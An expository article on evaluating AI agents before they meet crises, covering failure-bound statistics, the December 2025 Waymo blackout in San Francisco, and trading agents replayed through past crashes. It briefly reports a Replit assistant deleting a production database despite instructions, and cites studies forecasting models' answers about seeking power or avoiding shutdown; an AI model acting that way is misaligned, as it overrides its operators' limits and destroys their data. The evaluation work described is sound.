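# Evaluating AI agents before their first crisis

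## What a crisis regime is and why a clean record says little about it

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts for a person or a firm without approval for each action. Some trade shares, while others drive taxis or restart servers when an alarm goes off. Developers, insurers and regulators judge such an agent largely by its deployment history, the full record of its behavior in real use. For many agents, that history is short and calm.

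A crisis regime is a period, such as a crash, an outage or an emergency, when an agent's working conditions differ in kind from those in its record. A sudden fall in share prices is therefore a crisis regime for a trading agent that has never traded through one, but may not be for an agent that has traded through several. Crisis regimes are the extreme case of distribution shift, a change in the mix of situations an agent meets, after which past frequencies no longer apply.

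| | Trading | Driving | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated agent | An agent that buys and sells shares for a fund | A robotaxi | An agent that repairs the servers of an online shop |
| Deployment history | Its orders, the prices it got, its gains and losses | Its trips, its hard stops, its calls to remote staff | Its commands, the alarms it answered, what happened next |
| Distribution shift | Trading volume doubles in the weeks when companies report profits | Winter brings more rain and darkness | A holiday sale triples the number of visitors |
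| Crisis regime | A crash in which buyers disappear | A blackout that darkens a city's traffic lights, as Waymo's robotaxis met in San Francisco in December 2025 | An outage that takes down the servers and the agent's monitoring tools together |

Ordinary distribution shift is manageable if the history is good enough. Suppose a robotaxi makes an error on 0.1% of dry trips and 1% of wet ones. If the share of wet trips rises from a tenth to a half, an analyst can calculate in advance that the overall error rate should rise from 0.19% to 0.55%. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-critical machine-learning components, applies the same idea by keeping a separate failure probability for each situation. In a crisis regime, the situation is missing from the record, so there is no past error rate to reweight.

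A good record can end abruptly when conditions change. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language-model agents allocated the resources of a simulated firm over 132 months. Most of their failures clustered around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turned from favourable to adverse. The human player had spent the first 20 months building up cash, to a peak above $150 million, while most of the agents stayed near their initial $15 million. An assessor in month 35 would have found few failures in almost three years of history. The agents' low cash balances were visible, but only someone already thinking about a downturn would have worried about them.

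### Four differences between a crisis and ordinary use

Most obviously, a crisis brings inputs outside the range seen before. Prices fall faster than in any week on record, or six systems that have never failed together all report errors. Existing robustness tests mostly use more familiar inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with reordered data fields, new date formats and renamed commands. These tests are useful, since an agent that fails on a new date format is not ready for a market crash. But passing them is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a crash, because they change the form of the inputs and keep the meaning the same.

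A crisis also affects many agents at once. On a normal day, robotaxis get stuck one at a time, and staff deal with them in turn. A citywide event reaches every car in the same minute, and copies of one model are likely to react alike. When many agents make the same move at about the same time, it is called herding. Overload can also occur without a shock. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a repeated game in which language-model agents decide whether to request a limited resource. Among 154 agents in 43 experiments, none settled into the calibrated random strategy that would have steadied demand, even after 100 rounds of feedback. Instructions to be contrarian backfired. Of the agents that received them, 52% became "opportunistic", the type that drove the chronic overload. The game is a toy setting, but the result suggests that varied instructions may not produce varied behaviour.

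An agent's actions can also change the conditions it operates in. A sale that would barely move the price in a quiet market pushes it down in a crash, and every other agent then reacts to the lower price. Similarly, an operations agent that restarts forty servers at once may add enough load to bring down another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies direct effects on the environment as what separates agents from earlier generative AI, and warns of feedback loops and cascades that checks on individual agents cannot fully capture. These effects make a log hard to evaluate, because it records only what followed from the agent's actual actions and not the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

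Finally, a crisis can take away tools or human help. A price feed or map server may stop responding, and a supervisor who normally answers in ten seconds may have two hundred other calls waiting. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents many redundant tools for the same tasks and then silently changed which group was reliable in the middle of a session. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying. Frontier models went on calling the reliable tools alongside the rest, but weaker models often left them out. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of cruder faults, such as timeouts and error messages, by dividing the agent's success rate with the faults by its success rate without them. Neither test removes the human supervisor at the same time, which a real emergency may well do.

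These differences compound each other. A dead price feed is a nuisance for one trading agent, but if a thousand agents lose it together and all sell as a precaution, their sales become part of the crisis. An agent can therefore do well on a test that covers only unfamiliar inputs and still make a crisis worse.

### The rule of three

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose an agent fails on any given day with probability p, and the days are independent of one another. The chance of n days without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the harder a long clean run is to explain. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the clean run becomes a one-in-twenty fluke:

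(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound is p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, as a usable approximation for n above 30. For an agent with 1,000 clean days, the bound is 0.3% a day. An agent that failed at exactly this rate would still have about a two-in-three chance of at least one failure in a year.

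A failure bound calculated from a clean record depends heavily on the trials being independent. A company with 1,000 robotaxis can collect 1,000 car-days in a single day, but the cars share the weather, the software and the power grid. For an event that strikes the whole city, that is closer to one trial than to a thousand, and after one trial without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives the least confidence an assessor should have in a failure bound under different assumptions about correlation between tests.

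Even with perfect independence, though, the bound is about a mixture. Let c be the share of days that are crisis days. Then:

total failure rate = (1 − c) × ordinary failure rate + c × crisis failure rate

If an agent never fails on ordinary days but always fails in a crisis, and crises come once in 1,000 days on average, its overall failure rate is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.1% a day. That is below the 0.3% bound, so an agent can have a record of 1,000 clean days and still be certain to fail in its first crisis.

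Such a record would not be unusual, either. The chance that 1,000 days pass without a crisis is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so even an agent certain to fail in its first crisis would have that chance of reaching day 1,000 with a clean record. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, and few developers will keep the same model in place for that long.

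The daily average also doesn't show how bad the failure is. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% can have an excellent average. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database with a single command, despite instructions forbidding it.

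### Why ordinary days teach so little about crises

We have assumed so far that the 1,000 days could have included a crisis. Usually the developer can look back and see that there was none. The days are then evidence only about the ordinary failure rate and perhaps about how uncommon crises are.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in light of data, makes this exact. It multiplies the starting belief by the probability of the data. Let a be the ordinary failure rate and b the crisis failure rate. The probability of 1,000 clean ordinary days is (1 − a)¹⁰⁰⁰, which does not depend on b. If the starting beliefs about a and b are independent, the belief about b does not change. Someone who starts by treating every crisis failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely expects a rate of 50%, and still expects 50% after 1,000 or a million clean ordinary days.

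*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives a formula for planning software tests. It sorts situations into classes, estimates the failure rate in each class as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests in that class, and weights the result by how often the class occurs. An untested class therefore has an estimated failure rate of one half. For the agent with 1,000 clean ordinary days and a crisis once in 1,000 days, ordinary use contributes about 0.1% to the estimated daily risk and crises contribute 0.05%, a third of the total. More ordinary days reduce only the estimated risk from ordinary use, which the developer already understood. After 10,000 clean ordinary days, crises still contribute 0.05%, which is now five-sixths of the total.

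Without crisis data, an estimate of how often an agent will fail in a crisis depends entirely on the analyst's starting belief, which is an unreliable basis. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much that belief matters even when there are some data. After ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which supposedly neutral starting belief the analyst picks. With no trials, analysts who start from different beliefs have no data to bring their estimates closer together.

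To draw a conclusion about crises from ordinary days, a developer has to assume a link between the agent's behaviour in the two. Suppose the agent is at most ten times as likely to fail on a crisis day as on an ordinary one. The bound of 0.3% on ordinary days then becomes a bound of 3% on crisis days. If the multiple is a hundred, the bound is 30%. At around 330 it reaches 100%, and the clean record no longer limits the crisis failure rate at all. Data from ordinary days cannot show which multiple is right, so a developer who assumes ten has to defend that choice on other grounds. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) treats the general version of this problem and finds cases in which data cannot distinguish a model with such a restriction from one without it. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski calls the resulting trade-off the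 "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions lead to stronger conclusions that deserve less belief.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars, examining how much failure-free miles in one setting add to confidence about another. It looks for the least favourable starting belief that fits the assessor's stated assumptions. In one case, that belief leaves confidence about the second setting at zero. Few assessors would hold that belief, but one who wants a guarantee has to rule it out with something other than the failure-free miles.

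Rerunning an agent from well-chosen situations can answer questions that a longer log cannot. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's logs can establish before its operator changes the system. It tests "retry gates", which refuse a risky command and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 episodes could not settle whether either of two such gates was acceptable, because no logged episode showed the agent acting after a refusal. Rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states led to the same decisions as live tests, with half the agent calls. Applying logged results to the changed system also assumes that everything outside the declared change stays the same. A crisis is close to the reverse case, because the agent stays the same while its surroundings change.

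### Rare events and unseen conditions

Extrapolating from the worst moments in an agent's record can work for rare events but not for unseen conditions, though the two are easy to confuse. A rare event comes from the same process that produced the record. For example, a trading agent might add an extra zero once in a million routine orders, and enough further routine orders will eventually show this error. Unseen conditions come from a different process, so no number of orders in an open market will show what the agent does when the exchange halts trading.

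Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the best demonstration of what extrapolation can achieve. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then release it to answer billions. Recording only whether each test query passed or failed loses information, because a query that passed may still have had a 1% chance of failing. So they estimated that chance for every test query and called it the elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few queries where this probability is highest.

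Jones and colleagues then converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the score exceeded by only one query in n rises linearly with log n. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to much larger numbers of queries.

The method works rather well. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of its forecasts about misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. Its forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled the whole distribution instead of its extremes. When models answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the forecasts had an average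 error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but these forecasts cover failures that may not have happened once during testing, which makes them much more useful to a developer than a record of passed tests.

The method depends on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and do not study shifts. They note that trial releases can bring test queries closer to real ones but cannot handle changes over time. The straight line describes the tail of one distribution. When conditions change, the agent faces a different distribution with its own line, and the ten worst ordinary cases don't determine that line's slope or height. A blackout, for example, changes the conditions of every robotaxi trip rather than producing one unusually hard trip from the ordinary distribution.

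Extrapolation becomes useful again once there are crisis cases to extrapolate from. A thousand simulated crashes could support a forecast about the worst of a hundred thousand similar ones, if someone can produce the first thousand and defend them as realistic.

### Four ways to supply the link

Historical replay runs an agent through recorded past events as if they were happening now. Evaluators replay old crises to predict how an agent they have seen only in ordinary conditions will behave in the next crisis. This assumes that the next crisis will resemble the old ones and that the agent doesn't already know how they ended. If the agent does know, the test has an error called look-ahead bias.

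A synthetic stress scenario is an invented or altered crisis that developers use to test an agent. It can include conditions that no recorded crisis had, but the evidence it provides is only as good as the designer's assumptions about what happens in a crisis and how markets, streets or servers would respond.

A regulatory stress test is a test of severe conditions that an authority sets or requires. The authority decides what counts as severe, which at least prevents the developer from choosing a mild crisis.

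In red-teaming, testers search for situations in which an agent fails. One reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists, regardless of how often crises occur. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it supports confidence in the agent only if the testers applied the pressures a real crisis would create.

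## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and had driven more than 100 million driverless miles. By early evening, some of those cars were stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights on, and a few were in the way of emergency crews.

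Most of what is known about the day comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. Waymo (2026) answered the Commission's questions on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency, fire and police departments. Although the city argued for new rules and Waymo argued against them, the city used Waymo's main figures and added records that Waymo didn't have.

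### From noon to the suspension

Waymo detected dark traffic lights as early as noon. The company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours and kept carrying passengers. But according to city records, firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 PM found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that more units could get in.

At about 3 PM Waymo began calling some cars back to its depots because its own buildings had lost power. The trouble on the streets began at about 5 PM, when the cars' requests for human confirmation rose far above the usual level and the answers took longer to arrive.

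At 5:14 PM an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come for the car. At 5:32 the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area and repeated the message five minutes later, but a Waymo car was completely blocking Grant Avenue and delayed one of the fire units. A dispatcher who tried to get the car removed was still on hold at 5:53.

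Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM, nearly six hours after the first signals went dark and almost an hour after the surge in requests. Mayor Daniel Lurie later said he had called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the roads immediately. Some cars were still on the streets after the suspension, and reports of stuck robotaxis peaked between 6 and 8 PM. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

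Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or about 1.9 per car. The Commission defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest by hand, in at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

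Waymo said that some of the 1,593 stops had nothing to do with dark signals and came from congestion, erratic human drivers or routine events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. It had argued earlier that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car really needed help. The total is therefore not a count of failures at dark intersections. The 96% figure covers only how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a junction for forty minutes before driving off counts the same as one that hesitated for two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

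### Why the cars waited

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week. In some cases, though, the software requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. The worker sends advice, which the car normally acts on, but doesn't take over the driving.

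Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Asking for confirmation makes sense for a single car, since a short wait is better than a wrong guess at a busy junction, but it becomes a problem when hundreds of cars need confirmation from the same few people.

Outsiders did not know at first what had caused the traffic jams. Several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the remote staff. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggested three possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the link had failed, the cars had rejected the remote staff's advice, or Waymo had mishandled an excess of requests. Waymo's explanation, that a spike in requests created a backlog, is closest to the third.

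A small calculation shows how such a backlog grows. All the numbers are illustrative, because Waymo declined at the March hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes two minutes, so together they can answer five a minute. Suppose also that each car in the blackout sends one request every 100 minutes.

| Cars in the blackout (illustrative) | Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 55 minutes | Wait facing the next car |
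|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | None | None |
| 200 | 2 | Almost none | Under a second |
| 400 | 4 | One or two | About 25 seconds |
| 600 | 6 | 55 | 11 minutes |
| 800 | 8 | 165 | 33 minutes |

With up to 500 cars, the staff keep up. The short waits in the middle rows are averages from the standard formula for queues with random arrivals and random handling times. Above 500 cars, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, and a backlog builds. With 800 cars, 8 requests arrive each minute and the staff answer 5, so the backlog grows by 3 a minute. It reaches 165 after 55 minutes, which is roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension. The next car in line then waits 165 ÷ 5 = 33 minutes.

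Going from 200 to 400 cars adds only about 25 seconds to the wait, but adding another 200 brings it to 11 minutes and rising. A company that judged its confirmation rule by how quickly staff answered in small and medium outages would have had little warning of this delay.

A waiting car sends no further requests, which would reduce the backlog of 165 to about 127. But stranded cars also block other cars, as Smith observed in images of the blackout, and the blocked cars may then send requests. If every fifty waiting cars caused one extra request a minute, the backlog would reach about 220. Smith also argues that the order in which staff answer requests matters, because they may have to free one car before another can move. A system that treats each car as independent will not find the right order.

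Backlogs also outlast their causes. If requests fell back to two a minute, the ten workers could handle those and three waiting cars a minute, so 165 waiting cars would take another 55 minutes to clear. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

### The city on hold

Between about 3 and 8 PM, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers lost this time on a day when the 911 centre received 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls were up 58%. The large majority of the 911 calls did not involve robotaxis.

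SFMTA found 42 separate reports of robotaxi incidents between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. First responders had to move cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two of these. The city believes its count is far too low because its staff had more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents.

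The hotline had already failed six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Waymo's deployment history therefore contained a warning, but driving statistics would not have shown it because it concerned the company's phone line.

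Waymo was fairly defensive in its January filing. It called the outage a "novel challenge", stressed that its cars had recognized dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking. By March the company was less defensive. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, admitting that the company had not performed well. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Cooper also took full responsibility for the communication gaps.

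Waymo made two main technical fixes. Internal alerts now go off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. The company can also tell cars that a region is blacked out, so that they don't need to ask about every dark signal. Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

In the illustrative queue, the regional marking appears to be the stronger of the two fixes. If it halved the requests from 800 cars, the wait would fall from 33 minutes to about 25 seconds. Without it, Waymo would need 16 people instead of ten to stop the backlog from growing. The alerts are useful because the backlog grows by three cars a minute, from 15 after five minutes to 165 after 55. But both fixes are designed for dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, crowds and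 closed roads, and a message about a power cut would not help with any of these. The network needed to send the message might also be down.

### Which test would have found the fault

Of the four ways a crisis differs from ordinary use, unfamiliar inputs mattered least here. Each car could recognize a dark signal and usually get through the intersection. The failure came from hundreds of cars requesting help at once, stranded cars adding to the congestion, and human help running short. A test that varied only one car's inputs would have missed these causes.

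Replaying the smaller outages would not have exposed the fault either, because the staff had kept up during those. A simulation of one car at one dark signal would also have passed, because the car would either cross or ask and get a simulated answer immediately, as in the first row of the table. Repeating that simulation 7,000 times would not test the queue.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator for rare events. It adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments, to produce both camera images and the distance measurements of lidar, the car's laser sensor. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road, set the state of the traffic lights, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an encounter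 with an elephant.

Such a tool could presumably generate a convincing dark intersection, but the announcement describes scenes around a single Waymo car. It doesn't mention simulating a hotline or a fleet that shares a pool of remote workers, though Waymo may model those with other software. For the fault that appeared in December, a spreadsheet would have been more useful than photorealistic scenes.

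The spreadsheet would need to include how often a car in an outage asks for help, how long an answer takes, and how many people are on shift. Logs from the smaller outages could supply the first two. Using those outages to estimate rates would have been more informative than counting them as successes. The spreadsheet could then show whether the staff would still keep up if an outage affected the whole fleet. Nothing in Waymo's filing indicates that the company had done this calculation before the blackout.

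The estimate would still assume that cars send requests as often in a large outage as in a small one, but gridlock probably makes them send more. A careful tester would therefore repeat the calculation with two or four times the observed rate to find the fleet size at which the queue starts to grow. If that size is just above the current one, the company should not add cars until it has added staff or reduced the number of requests.

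Waymo would need a live exercise to test whether people will answer the phone, because a calculation cannot show this. Its real staff would receive a surge of simulated requests while city dispatchers call the hotline. The exercise could also include fault injection, the deliberate breaking of part of a working system, by removing some of the staff or one of the communication links.

### Emergency plans and the regulators

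San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, proposed something similar in its reply. Robotaxi companies would write emergency operations plans, consult the affected public agencies about them, and test them with those agencies. The tests would include tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined disaster, and, if a city requests them, exercises on real roads. Companies would have to update the plans as they add cars or expand their territory. They would also give local authorities the number, duration and location of their stops, information Waymo treats as confidential.

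The city wanted these requirements to scale with the size of the fleet and its service area. The queue calculation supports this, since the same outage is harmless with 400 cars and paralysing with 800. A plan that passed an exercise may therefore no longer work after the fleet has doubled. In LexisNexis' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly call for additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

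Koopman went further and argued that after a company gets a blackout wrong, regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", because a blackout is the easier case. San Francisco has planned for a major earthquake for years. SFMTA expects one to cause gas leaks, fires and damaged evacuation routes, and to require robotaxis to get out of the way quickly. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had also called for planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews.

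Strict proof is impossible because nobody can stage an earthquake. Koopman suggested a more practical option, that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its testing facilities and invite city officials. A drill can show how fast staff answer and crews retrieve cars, and what happens when a network goes down. It gives much weaker evidence about how many requests the cars would send to staff on damaged streets, so the organizers would have to assume a number and justify it.

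Waymo has opposed fixed standards in a related area. It told the Commission that a required response time for passenger support would impede innovation, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars can handle more problems without help. This argument has some merit, since a company needs fewer support staff when its cars need less help. It also supports using exercises, which test whether the whole system copes and leave the company free to achieve that with better software or more staff.

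The Commission had adopted little of this by the autumn of 2026. In May its staff asked Waymo to describe its procedures for protecting riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. On 14 August the staff approved Waymo's expansion into further parts of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the San Francisco blackout and the risk that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) treated the objection as outside the staff's authority. It left safe operation on the road to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and broader policy to the Commission's open rulemaking.

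San Francisco had asked for disaster planning to come early in that rulemaking. On 4 September a commissioner put forward a proposed ruling, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), for a vote no earlier than 8 October. It covers exemptions, airports, vehicles built without driver controls, the reinstatement of suspended permits and the disclosure of operating areas, but not emergency plans or joint exercises. It leaves only one first-track issue for later, the transport of unaccompanied minors, although the proceeding as a whole remains open.

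Other parts of the state government moved faster. On 28 April 2026, the DMV approved rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, as Zhou (2026) reported in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order robotaxis out of an emergency area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the message, according to a California Legislature analysis. These standards are demanding compared with a 53-minute hold, and a city can check them on any ordinary day, but they are much easier to meet then than when every dispatcher calls at once. In November the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) connects that order with construction zones on Highway 101, a separate problem.

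A state law, SB 1246, addresses the fault most directly. It was enacted on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). Companies will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions. If a fleetwide failure may endanger traffic or delay emergency crews, they must immediately tell the affected cities where their cars are and what state they are in, and send technicians to any cars that remote staff cannot recover. They must also report their response times to the DMV every quarter. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that a company will face a penalty if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes.

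The capacity rule rightly focuses on how many cars need help at the same moment. Its effect will depend largely on how companies estimate the maximum and whether they hire enough people to handle the connections, because Waymo said that in December, responses to cars' requests for help were delayed. The law's official summary does not mention joint exercises, and San Francisco still depends on cooperation for those. At the March hearing, city supervisors asked Waymo to join local agencies in a federally funded project to develop emergency protocols and resilience plans.

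## Trading agents replayed through past market falls

Past market crashes left much better data than past blackouts. An evaluator can look up the share price of every large American company on each day of March 2020, and which headlines had appeared before the market closed. This makes historical replay the obvious test for a trading agent that has never traded through a crash. Replays also take few resources, and evaluators can repeat them with every new model.

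### How a replay works

In these tests, a program collects prices, news and the state of the portfolio into a prompt, a language model replies with orders, and a simulator carries them out. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes the procedure most fully. Its benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The 2020 period includes the COVID crash, when a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost a third of its value in 23 trading days.

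The agent begins with $100,000 and can choose among 56 large companies, holding at most ten at a time. It makes decisions after the close of every fifth day. Its prompt describes the state of the market, lists the agent's cash and holdings, and gives each stock's recent returns, trading volume and distance from earlier highs. The prompt also includes up to three headlines per stock from the previous 72 hours, excluding any that appeared at or after the close. The model returns a list of purchases and sales, or an empty list to change nothing.

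The orders fill at the next morning's opening price, however far that is below the close the agent saw. The simulator also charges a cost for each order:

cost = 0.05% + overnight price gap ÷ 10 + daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily trading)

Suppose an agent sells $10,000 of a stock in which investors trade $1 billion a day. On a quiet day with no overnight gap and a volatility of 2%, the sale costs about 0.056%, or less than $6. In a crash with a 5% overnight gap and a volatility of 6%, it costs about 0.57%, or $57, on top of the $500 the shares lost overnight.

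An agent's simulated return can depend heavily on how its orders are assumed to be filled. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) tested a rule-based agent on five years of S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ethereum prices in the TradeArena test system. The agent gained 96.5% under ideal conditions, but only 13.6% when the simulator added delays, worse prices and rejected orders.

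Most replays measure losses by total return and maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low. A portfolio that goes from $100 to $120, then $90, then $130 has a return of 30% and a maximum drawdown of 25%. Neither number shows whether the agent chose well, because an agent with half its money in cash will lose less in any crash. Wang therefore subtracts the part of each return that comes from holding the market or a style of stock, such as fast-growing companies, which leaves a remainder called alpha. Another comparison replaces each stock the agent traded with a random one from the same sector. In 91 runs of six models, no alpha was statistically significant, and the agents' trades did about as well as the random ones.

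### The crash of 2020

At the market's peak on 19 February 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks on average. At the low on 23 March they had 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, only 42%. Wang concludes that they sold near the bottom and bought back late.

Selling did protect the agents during the fall. In a closer comparison of two of the models, the agents lost 16.6% between the peak and the low, about half the market's loss. But they gained less when prices recovered, because much of their money was in cash. The index fund gained 17.2% over 2020, and only one of the six models beat it on average in runs that hid names and dates. Such an agent might have satisfied an owner who needed the money in April, but one saving for retirement would have done better with the fund.

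The news didn't help the agents sell in time. Without headlines they lost 15.9% in the crash, which differs from their loss with headlines by 0.7 points, well within the noise.

Replay is better suited to comparing two versions of an agent in the same fall. When Wang told an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks dropped by 30.3 points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4. Two other changes helped in the slow decline of 2022 but hurt in 2020, so an evaluator who replayed only 2022 would have recommended both. A stricter instruction, to keep half the money in cash at all times, raised the agent's return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020. Letting the agents bet on falling prices hurt in 2020 because they placed their bets after the crash had happened.

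A single crash provides little evidence. An agent that decides every fifth day makes only four or five decisions per run over 23 trading days. Two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average because of the model's random choices. More runs reduce this noise, but they all go through the same crash. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in live trading. Positions opened on the same day share the same market, so treating them as independent made the uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow.

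### Knowing what happened next

A replay is only fair if the agent knows no more than a trader knew at the time. Look-ahead bias often comes from careless data handling. Many replays match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 appears beside the closing price from 16:00. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026 when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% when headlines were released at the right minute and trades were filled at the next open. All of the profit came from 178 headlines published after the close.

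The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are very large today, and an equal investment in each would have gained 40.1% in 2020, more than twice as much as the index fund. The list leaves out companies that a crisis ruined, so an agent in this replay can buy any falling stock without the risk that the company will go bankrupt, which is a serious gap in a test of crisis behaviour.

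Evaluators can check whether information about the future has leaked into an agent's prompts. Wang replays the model's recorded replies on copies of the market data in which everything after a chosen day is random. If a prompt from before that day changes, it contains a leak. The original check missed three of four leaks planted in the 2026 runs because it tested days on which the agent made no decision. After Wang moved the tests to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks planted across the three periods.

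*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested agents by letting them trade. Only 50 reported keeping their data in time order, and 47 reported trading costs.

Clean data does not remove what a model learned in training. If a model was trained on text up to 2024, that text included accounts of how the 2020 crash ended. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias, because the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

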